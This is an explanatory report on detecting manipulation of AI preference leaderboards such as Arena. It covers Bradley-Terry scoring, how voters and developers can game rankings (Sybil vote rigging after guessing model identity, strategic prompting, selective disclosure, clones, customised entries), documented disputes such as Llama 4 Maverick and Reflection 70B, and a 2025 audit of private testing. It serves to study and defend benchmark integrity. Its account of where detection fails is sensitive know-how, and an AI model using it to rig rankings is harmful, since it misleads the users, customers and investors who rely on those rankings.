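# Statistical Forensics for Detecting Manipulation of AI Leaderboards and Preference Arenas

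## How preference arenas rank models and how the rankings can be gamed

A preference arena is a website where people compare answers from two anonymous AI models and vote for the better one. The site's operator uses the votes to rank the models. Statistical forensics is the search for signs of manipulation in data that somebody else collected. Its methods come mostly from work on research fraud, election fraud and fake accounts on social networks. It makes sense to try them on preference arenas because anybody can vote and some people who can influence the ranking also profit from it.

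The largest of these sites is Arena, which researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, and the research group LMSYS started in 2023 as Chatbot Arena. It later became LMArena and announced its present name in January 2026. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), the paper that describes the site's methods, reports about 240,000 votes from some 90,000 users by January 2024. By June 2026 the site had passed 82 million votes and had more than 10 million visitors a month, according to *$100M in eight months* by Angelopoulos, a co-founder.

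*Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that consumers, investors and AI companies treat such rankings as a credible signal of quality. Developers therefore have good reason to want a high place. The operator, Arena, also has money at stake. It raised $200 million in October 2026 at a valuation of $3.1 billion, up from $1.7 billion in January, and reported annualised revenue of more than $100 million, according to HedgeCo.Net's *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026). Its funding announcement said that the world needs a neutral third party to test AI in real use and that Arena was taking on the role, as quoted in IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026). Arena makes money by selling evaluations to businesses and developers, and its *FAQ* lists AI labs, whose models it ranks, among the customers.

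### From a prompt to the leaderboard

When a user submits a prompt in Arena's battle mode, Arena draws two models and shows their answers side by side without names. It draws mostly uniformly from public models, but its April 2026 policy allows it to show new or leading models more often. At least one of the two models must be publicly available. The other may be a private variant, which a developer is testing under an alias before release.

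The user reads both answers, asks follow-up questions if neither stands out, and then picks a winner or declares a tie. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. Votes from the site's other modes, where users choose the models and know which is which, don't affect the ranking.

Arena then filters the votes. Chiang and colleagues described a keyword filter that discards conversations containing the name of a model or its maker, because a user who has read "I am Claude" is no longer voting blind. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records another filter, added in September 2025, that removes the votes of users with "statistically anomalous voting patterns". The entry doesn't give the test or the threshold, so outsiders cannot work out how many honest voters it excludes.

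Since May 2026 the ranking has also included battles that begin in ordinary chats. Arena had been converting 10% of its one-model conversations into battles, and it found that users favoured the answer on the left and that models from the same company as the model used earlier in the conversation had an advantage. Arena added a term to its statistical model for each bias. Neither bias came from cheating, but a naive test for manipulation could have picked up these systematic patterns in the votes.

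Finally, Arena refits the whole ranking with the new votes included. A model needs at least 1,000 votes before it appears on the leaderboard, and usually collects more.

### The Bradley-Terry model

The first leaderboard, which Zheng, Sheng and colleagues (2023) published in *Chatbot Arena*, used the Elo system from chess. Elo adjusts both players' ratings after every game, so recent results weigh more than old ones and the order of the games affects the ratings. This suits chess players, who improve with practice, better than it suits AI models that stay fixed between battles. In December 2023 the organisers switched to the Bradley-Terry model, which gives more stable ratings and precise confidence intervals, according to LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023).

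The Bradley-Terry model gives each competitor a single number, its strength. If model A has strength a and model B has strength b, then

P(A beats B) = e^a / (e^a + e^b) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a)).

Win probabilities depend only on the difference between two models' strengths. Adding the same constant to every strength leaves these probabilities unchanged, so whoever estimates the strengths has to choose a reference point, for example by setting one model's strength to zero.

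Arena can't observe the strengths directly, so it estimates them by maximum likelihood, which means finding the strengths that would make the recorded votes most probable. With only two models, if A wins 60 battles out of 100, its estimated win rate is 60%, which corresponds to a difference in strength of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. With many models, a computer searches for the strengths that maximise the sum, over all votes, of the logarithm of the probability that the formula assigns to the actual winner.

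The most important property for manipulation is that all the models' scores are estimated together. If A beats B in 60% of battles and B beats C in 60%, the formula predicts that A will beat C in about 69%, even if A and C have never met. Votes between B and C therefore affect A's estimated score, so someone can change A's ranking partly through battles that don't include A.

Arena also weights each vote by the inverse of the probability that its sampling rule would draw that pair of models, so a vote on a common pair counts for less than a vote on a rare one. This is meant to estimate the scores the models would have received if every pair had been equally likely.

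An Arena score is the Bradley-Terry strength on a scale that resembles chess ratings, where a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. The win rate for a given gap is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap/400)).

A 10-point lead corresponds to winning 51.4% of battles, a 50-point lead to 57%, a 100-point lead to 64% and a 200-point lead to 76%.

### Why small gaps make ranks unstable

Most gaps near the top of the leaderboard are tiny. When Hays and colleagues wrote in early 2026, the model in first place beat the model in 20th place only 58% of the time. By the formula above, that is a gap of about 56 points, or an average of 3 points between neighbours. A model with a 3-point lead over the neighbour below wins 50.4% of their battles.

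Whether such a gap is measurable depends on the number of votes. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that, over many repetitions, captures the true value 95% of the time. For a model that meets opponents of about its own strength, this interval is roughly plus or minus 680 points divided by the square root of the number of battles, ignoring ties and uncertainty in the opponents' scores. That is about 22 points either way after 1,000 battles, Arena's minimum, and about 7 after 10,000. Distinguishing two neighbouring models 3 points apart would take roughly 100,000 battles for each, but Hays and colleagues put the usual number at thousands to tens of thousands per model.

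Chance alone therefore decides many of the exact ranks. To show this, Arena has published both a raw rank and a rank spread for each model since November 2025. The raw rank orders models by score and allows no ties. The rank spread gives the best and worst ranks compatible with every model's interval. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above its own. Its worst is one plus the number of other models whose intervals reach above the bottom of its own. For example, a model's interval might run from 1493 to 1507, with fifteen other models' intervals reaching above 1493 and three of those lying wholly above 1507. Its raw rank could then be 8, while its spread would run from 4 to 16.

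People tend to quote the raw rank, which helps anyone trying to game the site. Where neighbouring models are 3 points apart, a small boost in score moves a model up several places. The boost is also hard to detect, because random variation in honest votes causes jumps of the same size. Confidence intervals don't protect against this, because they measure only the uncertainty from a limited number of votes and assume the votes are genuine, so rigged votes narrow them just as honest votes do.

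### Who can manipulate a ranking

Any voter can attempt vote rigging, which means voting for a chosen model, or against its rivals, regardless of how good the answers are. The arena hides model names during voting, so the rigger must first guess from the text which model wrote it. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* reports that an attacker can identify the model with more than 95% accuracy, and that a simulated attack then needed roughly a thousand votes to alter the leaderboard. One person may cast these votes through many Sybil accounts, which pose as independent users.

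Voters can also favor a model through their choice of prompts, which *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) calls strategic prompting. For example, a supporter of a model that is unusually good at Amharic could write every prompt in Amharic and then vote honestly for the better answer. The supporter never has to identify which model wrote which answer, and each vote would survive scrutiny. This is hard to define as misconduct, because an Amharic speaker with no stake in the outcome would do the same.

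Developers can game the rankings through the models they submit. Under selective disclosure, a developer tests several versions and publishes only the result it likes, so a lucky score can pass for quality. This practice was at the centre of a public dispute in 2025, in which Arena replied that any developer may submit as many variants as the site has capacity for. A developer can also exploit luck openly by entering clones, which are identical or nearly identical copies of one model. Every copy appears on the leaderboard, and the developer benefits from whichever ranks highest. Fleisig and colleagues describe a less obvious method, in which a developer enters copies of some other model that usually loses to its own but beats a close rival. Each copy gives the developer's model easy wins and the rival extra losses. The researchers trace the weakness to the Borda count, an old voting rule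 that scores candidates by how many others rank below them. Ratings from the Bradley-Terry model implicitly follow this rule, and voting theorists have long known that extra candidates can distort it.

A developer can also enter a model that differs from the one it releases. In April 2025, Arena said that Meta should have made clear that its Llama 4 Maverick entry was a version customised to please human voters (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). The votes in such a case may all be sincere, but they are for a model that the public does not get.

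The operator has the most power over the ranking and can use it without false votes. Arena decides how often each model appears and when to retire one. Its policy lists ordinary reasons for retirement, such as the existence of a newer model in the same series or of cheaper and better models from several companies. Arena also maintains that its weighting keeps scores unbiased whatever the sampling probabilities are. Weighting can correct for pairs that meet too often or too seldom, but it cannot replace missing battles, and a model with few battles keeps a wide confidence interval. A single score also describes a model poorly if, say, the model beats most rivals at coding but loses to them at poetry. Its score then depends on which opponents remain in the pool, and retiring some of them can change it.

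### Who holds the evidence

Each of these practices would leave its marks in different data, and much of that data never leaves the operator.

| Practice | Marks it might leave | Who can look for them |
|---|---|---|
| Vote rigging | Accounts that keep choosing one model; bursts of votes; shared network addresses | The operator. Outsiders have only released pairings and winners |
| Prompts that favour a model | An unusual share of one language or subject | The operator, and outsiders where prompts are public |
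| Selective disclosure | Many aliases from one developer, few of which reach the leaderboard | The operator and the developer. Outsiders can collect codenames from battles |
| Clones | Near-identical answers; a head-to-head record close to 50% | Outsiders in part, by prompting both models |
| Entry that differs from the release | Answers that differ in style or length from the public model's | Anyone with answers from both |
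| Uneven sampling | Large differences in battles per model | The operator in full. Outsiders through vote counts |
| Removal of models | A model that stops appearing in battles | Anyone, through Arena's public list of retired models |

Outsiders can only partly check the rankings. Arena publishes its ranking code, and the *Arena-Rank* documentation shows how to fit a leaderboard in a few lines of code from a public file listing the two models and the winner of each battle. Other releases include prompts. The published scores are also useful on their own. In *Arena AI Model ELO History*, mayerwin charts them over time to look for models that got worse after launch, and the same chart would show a sudden unexplained rise.

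In its older *Chatbot Arena Policy*, Arena promised that from July 2025 it would share all the vote data behind the public leaderboard so that anyone could reproduce it. In its April 2026 policy, Arena refers to releasing a fraction of the votes. It still claims that anyone can audit the leaderboard with public data, but outsiders can only check that the code does what Arena describes and study the released sample. They cannot confirm that the full set of votes produces the published scores, or examine the votes that the filters removed.

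Arena also removes identifying details from the data it shares, because conversations with a chatbot can be private. This makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether forty votes came from forty people or from one. Finding out requires account histories, network addresses and exact vote times, which the operator can hold in full. Arena draws on such records for its bot protection, its limits on how fast a user can vote, and its detection of malicious users.

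Outsiders can examine developers most easily, because anyone can query their models. The operator is in the best position to examine voters. The operator's own choices are harder to investigate, because the operator itself holds the fullest record of them.

### What a statistical test can establish

A statistical test starts from a null hypothesis, a precise statement of what the data should look like if nothing unusual is happening. For example, if a voter has seen model X in 20 battles and chosen it in 16, the null hypothesis might be that the voter picks X half the time, as if by tossing a coin. The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. Here that is the chance of 16 or more heads in 20 tosses, about 0.6%, so the voter looks suspicious.

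But X may simply be a good model. If it is rated 100 points above its typical opponent, honest voters choose it 64% of the time, and the chance that one of them picks it at least 16 times in 20 rises to about 10%, so the same votes are much weaker evidence of manipulation. A small p-value is evidence against the specific null hypothesis the investigator chose. It is not the probability that the voter is innocent, and it cannot distinguish someone paid to rig the vote from someone who prefers short answers.

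An investigator also has to choose a cut-off. Suppose the rule is to flag anyone who picks X at least 17 times in 20. About 3.7% of honest voters would be flagged by luck, and these are false positives. Statistical power is the probability that the test catches manipulation when it occurs. A rigger who recognises X most of the time and chooses it in 80% of battles would reach 17 out of 20 only 41% of the time, so the test's power against that rigger is 41%. With 100 battles per voter and a cut-off of 73, the false-positive rate stays near 4% while power rises to about 97%.

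Those extra battles are hard to get. If 100 models share the battles evenly, each model appears in one battle out of 50, so a voter needs around 1,000 battles to see a particular model 20 times. A rigger who spreads votes over many accounts will leave only a handful of votes on the target model in each, so a test of one account at a time will have very little power.

The last quantity is the base rate, the share of voters who are rigging. Suppose 100 of 100,000 accounts belong to riggers, and a test has 80% power and a 1% false-positive rate. It flags 80 riggers and 999 honest users, so only about 7% of the flagged accounts belong to riggers. A stricter cut-off with a false-positive rate of 0.01% would flag only about ten honest users, but it would also miss more riggers. If there were 10,000 riggers instead of 100, about 90% of the accounts flagged by the original test would belong to riggers.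 Investigators seldom know the base rate. An operator that only excludes flagged votes from the ranking can tolerate many false positives, but someone who wants to accuse a named company of cheating cannot.

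## Documented leaderboard disputes and how each came to light

The three best-documented disputes over AI leaderboards began without a statistical test. In two, outsiders ran or used a model and found that it did not match its advertised results. In the oldest, a competition's organisers counted uploads to their own server. One dispute took place on a preference arena, and the other two concerned fixed tests with answer keys, where it is easier to establish what went wrong.

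### Baidu and the ImageNet test server, 2015

ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs. From 2010, researchers competed each year to build programs that could name the objects in them. The organisers kept the labels of the test images secret. Teams uploaded their programs' guesses to a server, which returned an error rate, and the rules allowed two uploads a week. Each score reveals a little about the hidden labels, so a team with unlimited uploads could keep adjusting its program to fit those particular images.

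In May 2015 a team at Baidu reported an error rate of 4.58%, ahead of Google's 4.82% and Microsoft's 4.94%. On 2 June the organisers announced that the team had used at least 30 accounts to upload results at least 200 times between 28 November 2014 and 13 May 2015. The rules allowed about 48 uploads in that time. The team made more than 40 of its uploads within five days in March.

Baidu apologised and added a note to its paper. The organisers warned that the results might not be comparable with other teams' results, and asked the team not to use the server or enter the competition for a year. Baidu then dismissed the team's leader, who it said had told junior engineers to exceed the limit.

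The 30 accounts made 200 uploads over nearly 24 weeks, an average of about seven each, far below what the rules allowed a single account. Checking one account at a time could easily have missed the violation, and the organisers had to link the accounts before they could compare the total with the limit. Sybil accounts in an arena pose the same problem. The log was proof that the team broke the rule, but it could not be used to work out how much of the team's 0.24-point lead over Google came from the extra uploads.

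### Reflection 70B, 2024

In September 2024 Matt Shumer, who ran the startup HyperWrite, released a language model called Reflection 70B and described it as the best open-source model in the world. He made it by further training Meta's Llama 3.1 70B on synthetic data from the company Glaive. Anyone could download the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Shumer announced scores that included 89.9% on MMLU, which has exam questions in 57 subjects, and 99.2% on GSM8K, which has school mathematics problems.

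The mathematics score immediately raised doubts. More than 1% of the answers in GSM8K's key were probably wrong, so even a model that solved every problem correctly should have scored below 99%. Within days, Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, ran the published weights and got a lower MMLU score than that of Llama 3.1 70B, the model Shumer had started from.

Shumer blamed a faulty upload and gave testers access to a private version over the internet. Artificial Analysis got better results from it but could not check which model was answering. Some users concluded from its replies that it was passing their questions to Anthropic's Claude. Shumer apologised for announcing the project too early. In October, Glaive's founder, Sahil Chaudhary, denied using Claude and blamed a bug in the scoring code for part of the excess in the reported scores. His own rerun gave about 95% on GSM8K.

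The failed replication was good evidence that the published weights performed worse than the published scores indicated. It did not establish whether anyone had meant to deceive, because a bug could also have inflated the scores.

### Llama 4 Maverick, 2025

Meta released two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, with downloadable weights in April 2025. Its announcement credited "an experimental chat version" of Maverick with an Arena score of 1417, second to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. In *Initial impressions of Llama 4*, the programmer Willison at first attributed this rank to the released model, then added a correction after noticing the wording.

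The label was public from the first day, and Arena's listing also had "Experimental" in the name. People learned what the label meant only when they tried the downloadable version, which lacked the expressive, emoji-filled answers they had seen in Arena, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that several testers also found large differences between the model's Arena results and its performance elsewhere, even with the system prompt Meta recommended.

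Meta told The Verge that the entry was a version optimised for chat and that it experimented with many versions. Despite its headline, heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that Arena's rules did not specifically forbid customised versions. It criticises Meta for never warning readers that the result did not apply to the free model. Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, denied a separate charge that Meta had trained the models on test questions. He attributed the models' uneven quality to hosting services that were still setting them up, which could explain poor answers from some hosts but not why the Arena entry wrote in a different style.

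On 8 April Arena said that Meta's reading of its policy "did not match what we expect from model providers". According to the statement, which Willison reproduced, Arena released more than 2,000 battles for public review and promised to add the downloadable Maverick to the ranking and tighten its policy. By 12 April it ranked 32nd. The Decoder cautions that many models' scores differed only slightly, so rank alone is a poor measure of how much weaker the downloadable version was.

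This is the clearest case of leaderboard gaming on a preference arena, because nobody disputes that the second-place model was a customised version and that the downloadable version ranked far lower. Whether it was also cheating depends on how much weight one gives to the word "experimental" and to a policy that did not prohibit the practice.

### What the controls for style found

The released battles suggest why voters liked the entry. Its answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted than its rivals', with frequent emoticons. Arena could already estimate how much some of these features were worth, because in 2024 it had added terms for style to the Bradley-Terry model. In simplified form:

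P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b + g₁z₁ + g₂z₂ + …)).

Here a and b are the models' strengths, as before. Each z measures how the two answers differ in one feature, such as length or the number of headings. Each g is the effect of that feature on voters. Arena estimates the effects and the strengths together from the votes.

Suppose models A and B are equally good in substance, but A writes longer answers and the length term adds 0.2. A then wins 55% of their battles, and the ordinary Bradley-Terry model would rate it about 35 points higher. The extended model attributes the lead to length and gives both the same score. It can separate the effect of length from a difference in substance because it estimates the effect of length from all battles, including those between other models and those in which A wrote the shorter answer.

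With the control on, the experimental Maverick fell from second place to fifth. Arena's later analysis, *Sentiment Control*, added controls for emoji count and tone. To measure tone, a Google model sorted conversations into five classes from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, and a positive tone still had a strong effect even when Arena left formatting out of the model. When Arena controlled for all these features, the experimental Maverick and xAI's Grok-3 dropped in the ranking, while Anthropic's more subdued Claude 3.7 rose.

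A fall of this kind would be a poor test for misconduct, because a model that writes long, cheerful answers will fall whether its developer tuned it for the arena or thought customers would like that style. When Arena introduced the first version of the control, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini dropped below most of the leading models, while Meta's own Llama-3.1-405B rose substantially. The control may also remove some real quality from the scores. Arena acknowledges that its analysis is observational and that a positive tone may accompany better answers.

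The control also did not account for most of the difference between the two Mavericks. Adjusting for length and formatting lowered the experimental version by three places, whereas the downloadable version ranked thirty places lower. The ranks come from different days, so they are not strictly comparable, but the customised version evidently had advantages beyond length and layout. Arena had to enter the released model to find its rank.

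### Allegations of vote rigging

All these disputes concerned what developers submitted or reported. As of early December 2026, there is no publicly confirmed case of vote rigging on a live preference arena. Arena said in January 2025 that it knew of no attempt. The attacks in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* and *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) are evidence that rigging is possible, but they took place in offline simulations.

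The most specific allegation came from an anonymous Reddit user, who claimed to have rigged votes on Arena with a script while betting on the ranking, and to have made at least $10,000. The user thought others were probably doing the same, especially companies like Google. Logan Kilpatrick, who works at Google, replied that Google did not.

Arena replied that a Python script would not get past its defences and that an attacker might not notice when the site discarded their votes. It also promised to publish a test in which such an attack fails. Other users said the post was then taken down at Arena's request. Some noted that Arena had not claimed to have found and discarded these votes, although the confession was detailed enough to make them easy to look for.

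The claim remains unproven. A winning bet is not evidence of rigging, because a gambler can also win by backing the better model. A script that casts votes may have no effect if Arena discards them. Arena's records could have settled both points.

Arena's filter for anomalous voting patterns doesn't settle the matter either, because Arena has not said whether the voters it excludes are trying to rig the rankings, are bots with some other purpose, or are users who click without reading.

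### Betting markets as a motive

The Reddit story is at least plausible, because there is money to be made. Polymarket and Kalshi, prediction markets where people trade contracts on future events, both offer monthly contracts on the top spot in Arena's text ranking. A contract pays one dollar if the outcome happens and nothing otherwise, so a price of 20 cents implies a probability of roughly 20%.

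Monthly trading on Polymarket's version peaked at $36.3 million in December 2025, according to DeFi Rate's *Google leads the race for November's best AI model* (2026). The article's monthly figures total about $202 million on Polymarket from August 2025 to October 2026, compared with about $12 million on Kalshi. By the last three months of that period, Polymarket's volume had fallen to between $3 million and $4.3 million a month. Trading volume greatly overstates what a rigger could win, because the same contract can change hands many times and a rigger can take only what other traders are willing to stake at a good price.

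Castle's *Will prediction markets turn your platform into a bot target* explains when manipulation would be profitable. Castle sells bot protection, so it has an interest in the threat, but the arithmetic is simple. In its example, a campaign raises the chance of a favourable result from 20% to 70%, which adds $50,000 to the expected payout for someone holding 100,000 contracts. The campaign is worthwhile if the accounts, network addresses and risk of failure cost less than that.

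Rigging a leaderboard is easier when the top scores are close. On 24 November 2026, three Google models led the text ranking: Gemini 4 Carbon with a score of 1539, Argon with 1528 and Neon with 1523. Kalshi's contracts are on individual models, so a rigger who had bet on Argon would have had to close a gap of 11 points, the difference between winning 50% and 51.6% of battles. Polymarket's contracts, which held most of the money, are on companies. That market was harder to manipulate because a rigger betting against Google would have had to lift another company's model above all three.

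The contracts also have fixed deadlines. For December 2026, Kalshi checks the ranking at 10 a.m. New York time on the 31st and Polymarket checks it at noon. Both use the ranking without style control, so a model tuned like the experimental Maverick would get the full benefit of its style.

The deadline matters because a market can pay out before a ranking is corrected, as happened with a Spotify chart. In June 2026, Kalshi's traders gave the singer Malcolm Todd about a 2.5% chance of having a number-one song on Spotify in the United States that month. Todd's "Earrings" then jumped to the top of the daily chart, and Kalshi paid out. Spotify later removed more than 500,000 artificial streams and moved the song down to fourth. Castle notes that nobody has publicly proved a link between the streams and the bets, and that there is no evidence that Todd or Todd's team was involved.

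On Arena, too, a gambler's false votes would only have to remain counted until the leaderboard is checked to settle the bet. An investigator would want to compare votes from the last days before that deadline with votes from an ordinary week. Asking who benefits from a model's success, as investigators usually do, would help little because the gambler may have no connection to the developer.

### Why the lack of a confirmed case proves little

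*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* found in simulations that a few hundred extra votes could improve a model's rank. For a model with 10,000 battles, 300 votes are 3% of the total. Even Arena, which has the account records, would find it hard to pick out those votes if they were spread over many accounts and several weeks.

Arena also has mixed incentives. Its customers pay for evaluations they can trust, so it has good reason to catch vote rigging but also to keep quiet about it. Nothing suggests that Arena has concealed a case, but a lack of public reports doesn't show that nobody has attacked the site, because Arena could discard bad votes without announcing it.

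The lack of reported rigging is more reassuring if rigging was likely to become public. Suppose somebody starts with a 50% belief that rigging has occurred. If they think the public would have heard of it one time in ten, hearing nothing should lower that belief only to about 47%. If they think the public would have heard nine times in ten, it should fall to about 9%. The lower chance of discovery seems more realistic, since the operator holds the evidence and an effective attack can be small.

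None of this makes rigging likely. Castle concedes that the simulations cannot show how much an attack would cost against Arena's present defences. An attack may cost more than the bet would pay.

### Why exposed cases do not reveal how common gaming is

The same problem affects the cases that did come to light. Baidu's excess uploads and Meta's customised entry show that developers sometimes game leaderboards, but both became public in ways that may be unusual. ImageNet's organisers had a log of Baidu's uploads because every team had to use their server. If a developer runs a published test a thousand times on its own computers and reports the best result, nobody else has a log of the other runs.

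Because Meta published Maverick's weights, Arena could enter the released model next to the customised one, and users could try it for themselves. Had Maverick been available only through Meta's own servers, Arena would have had to trust Meta to supply the same model that its customers got. The problems with Reflection 70B came to light in a similar way, since anyone could download it and repeat the tests. Developers who publish their weights are easier to check, so these two cases don't show that they cheat more.

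Suspicions of manipulation usually remain unconfirmed when there is no second version to compare. The Decoder reported that Andrej Karpathy, who used to work at OpenAI and Tesla, began to doubt Arena after a Gemini model led the ranking by a wide margin but disappointed him in his own use. The model's lead may have come from gaming, or Karpathy may want different things from a model than most voters do, and the ranking alone isn't enough to tell which.

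Three well-known disputes could be most of the serious ones or a tiny fraction of them. To estimate the rate of gaming, an auditor would have to check a random sample of entries, regardless of complaints, and know how often the check misses gaming. If the check catches half of all gamed entries, never flags a legitimate one and finds five in a sample of 100, the best estimate is that ten of the 100 were gamed. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) took a step toward such an estimate in *The Leaderboard Illusion* by studying private testing on Arena across many developers. They counted 27 private variants from Meta alone in the run-up to Llama 4.

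## The 2025 audit of private testing, sampling and model removal on Arena

The audit began after Cohere, a Canadian company that develops AI models for businesses, noticed that Arena seemed to show its downloadable model Aya Expanse less often than proprietary models. Its researchers asked Arena about this in November 2024 and learned that some developers were testing several private model variants at once. They then collected evidence, which Singh and colleagues published in spring 2025.

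Eight of the thirteen authors worked for Cohere or its research arm. A ninth worked for the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit that also has models on the leaderboard. The paper discloses Cohere's role, and its proposed reforms would help developers in Cohere's position. The Decoder also noted that Cohere may be among the companies the platform disadvantages. But Cohere could do much of this work only because it was a competitor. Arena sends developers the prompts that their models have to answer and, on request, gives them 20% of the battle records involving those models, so a researcher with no stake in the ranking would have had less data.

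### Where the data came from

The paper's totals are 2 million battles, 243 models and 42 developers. They combine four sources:

| Source | Size | Period | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battles that Arena published or gave to Cohere | About 2 million | April 2023 to January 2025 | Changes in the languages people use |
| Prompts that Arena sent to Cohere's models | 197,217 conversations | November 2024 to April 2025 | Repeated prompts |
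| Past versions of the leaderboard | 14,300 entries | January 2024 to April 2025 | Shares of battles, removed models |
| Battles collected by a script | 5,864 | January to March 2025 | Private variants, sampling rates |

Arena leaves battles with private variants out of the data it releases, so the audit could not use that data to find them. The findings on private testing and sampling rates depend on the 5,864 scraped battles, about 0.3% of the total.

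The script opened Arena in a browser and ran about 150 battles a day. It asked both models who they were, then asked a question almost any model would get right, such as the capital of England, and voted for a tie. Arena's filter for conversations that reveal a model's identity should have kept these votes out of the ranking.

### Private variants and their makers

After a vote, Arena showed only an alias for a private variant, so the researchers inferred its maker from the model's responses about its identity. For example, 73 responses from a model with the alias "kronus" identified it as Llama, trained by Meta. The researchers attributed 27 private variants on the main leaderboard to Meta, 10 to Google and 7 to Amazon. They found another 16 from Meta in about 500 battles from Arena's separate leaderboard for models that interpret images. They could not identify the makers of the models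 behind 14 aliases.

Some attributions are much firmer than others. Answers from Google's "enigma" identified its maker 220 times, whereas those from seven of Meta's 27 variants, "unicorn-engine-1" to "unicorn-engine-7", did so only 18 times in total. Such answers can also be wrong. Arena was testing experimental routers, which pass each prompt to another company's model, and their answers identified them as ChatGPT or as a Google model. The researchers recognised the routers by their names. Answers from a model that another company built on Llama could similarly identify it as Meta's. Still, Meta had said that it experimented with many versions, and Arena did not dispute the count of 27.

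The script is unlikely to have missed many variants that stayed on the site for several days. A variant that appears in 2% of battles has only about a 5% chance of being absent from a single day's sample of 150. But the script would have missed all tests before January or after March, and the period it covered included Meta's preparations for Llama 4. Timing may therefore partly explain Meta's lead over other developers. One caption in the paper places all 27 variants in March, but the paper's sampling records show two of them on the site in February.

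The evidence for earlier private testing is circumstantial. A Gemini model from Google took first place on 14 November 2024, an OpenAI model replaced it on 20 November, and another Gemini model regained the lead a day later. Singh and colleagues argue that Google could hardly have done this without testing several variants at once. But two overlapping tests would have been enough, so the episode is not evidence of testing on Meta's scale.

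In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, Arena disputed several of the findings. It rejected the charge that its policy was unstated, because on 1 March 2024 it had published rules for testing unreleased models. Each side is partly right. The rules were public, but they evidently did not make clear that every developer may test multiple variants, since Arena promised in the same reply that a future version would "explicitly state" this.

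The two sides also disagree about fairness. Arena says that testing was open to every developer and that large companies submit more variants because they develop more models. It added that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for companies like xAI and OpenAI. Cohere's researchers found six of Cohere's unreleased models in the scraped data and said the company had tested none before the study. They also found no private variants from academic laboratories and concluded that only some developers knew about the option. This is weak evidence, since a university group may have only one model to test. Still, any developers who did not know about private testing would have gained little from its being open to everyone.

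Arena's comparison also suggests that the scraping missed some variants. It implies roughly three to five each from xAI and OpenAI, whereas the researchers found one from xAI and three from OpenAI. Arena's count ran about a month longer, which may explain the difference.

### How often each model appeared

A model's sampling rate is the share of a day's battles in which it appears. Each battle has two models, so if 60 models were sampled evenly, each would appear in 3.3% of battles. Singh and colleagues compared developers by the highest rate that any of their models reached on a day with at least 100 scraped battles. Google and OpenAI each reached 34%, xAI 22%, Meta 17.9% and the start-up Reka 3.3%.

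These figures come from small samples. Google's "enigma" appeared in 52 of 152 battles on 31 January, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 in 34 of 100 on 28 February, and Reka's model in 5 of 151 on its best day. The 95% confidence interval for GPT-4.5's share of battles runs from about 25% to 44%, and Reka's from about 1% to 8%, so sampling error can't explain the gap between the two.

Maximum daily rates exaggerate the differences between developers, because a developer with more models has more chances of an unusually high day. Suppose a developer has nine models, each with a true rate of 5% of battles. If 150 battles were scraped each day for 30 days, the highest daily rate would typically be about 11%. Average rates would have been fairer to compare, although chance variation of this kind would not produce a rate of 34%.

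Arena did not deny that it showed some models more often. It said it favours the best models, whoever makes them, to improve users' experience, and that the biggest companies often have several of the best. This doesn't fully explain the peaks, because those of Google, xAI and Meta all came from private variants. Singh and colleagues suggest that the peaks also arose because Arena gave new models extra weight and treated private variants as new.

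They wanted Arena to adopt a sampling rule that its own researchers had proposed in 2024. The rule draws each pair of models with a probability proportional to

√(V/n) − √(V/(n + 1)),

where V is the estimated variance of the pair's results and n is the number of battles the pair has had. The expression measures how much one more battle would reduce the uncertainty. A pair with 100 battles would come up about eight times as often as an equally variable pair with 400. This rule would also favour newcomers such as GPT-4.5 in its first days, but it would give no bonus for being popular or highly ranked. The disagreement is about whether an arena should spend its votes on entertaining users or on measuring every model equally well.

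### Who received the data

Frequent appearances make a model's score more precise and can also give its developer more data. A developer that runs the model on its own servers receives every prompt that users send to it. Singh and colleagues estimated each developer's share of this data from the number of battles its public models had appeared in. They put OpenAI's share at 20.4% and Google's at 19.2%. Proprietary models together had 61.4%, compared with 29.7% for 83 open-weight models and 8.8% for 41 fully open-source models. The study classed a downloadable model as open-weight if its licence had restrictions and as fully open-source if its licence was more permissive.

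Arena disputed the 8.8%, saying that open models made up 40.9% by its own statistics and that the researchers had left out open-weight models such as Llama and Gemma. The two figures differ mostly because they define "open" differently. The paper's two open categories add up to 38.5%, close to Arena's figure.

Comparing two giant companies with 83 separate models also makes the imbalance look more extreme than it is. If the other 119 of the 243 models were proprietary, they had on average about 1.7 times as much data per model as the open models. Some of that difference would arise under any policy that favours new or highly ranked models.

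Battle shares are only a rough guide to how much data developers received. They leave out private variants, so they understate the data that went to companies with many of them. They also include battles by models that were hosted by a company other than their developer, and in those cases the developer did not automatically see the prompts.

Old prompts are useful to a developer partly because users repeat themselves, so a developer with a large collection of last month's prompts has already seen some of the prompts that will be used in next month's test. Of the prompts sent to Cohere's models in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January, or 9% counting close paraphrases.

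### The ArenaHard experiment

To find out how much such data might help, Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a Cohere model with 7 billion parameters (its adjustable numbers). The versions differed only in the share of training examples that came from Arena battles, which was 0%, 30% or 70%. The rest came from Cohere's own collection of instructions, mathematics, code and multilingual tasks. Each version had the same number of training steps, and the researchers did not tune the settings to favour any version.

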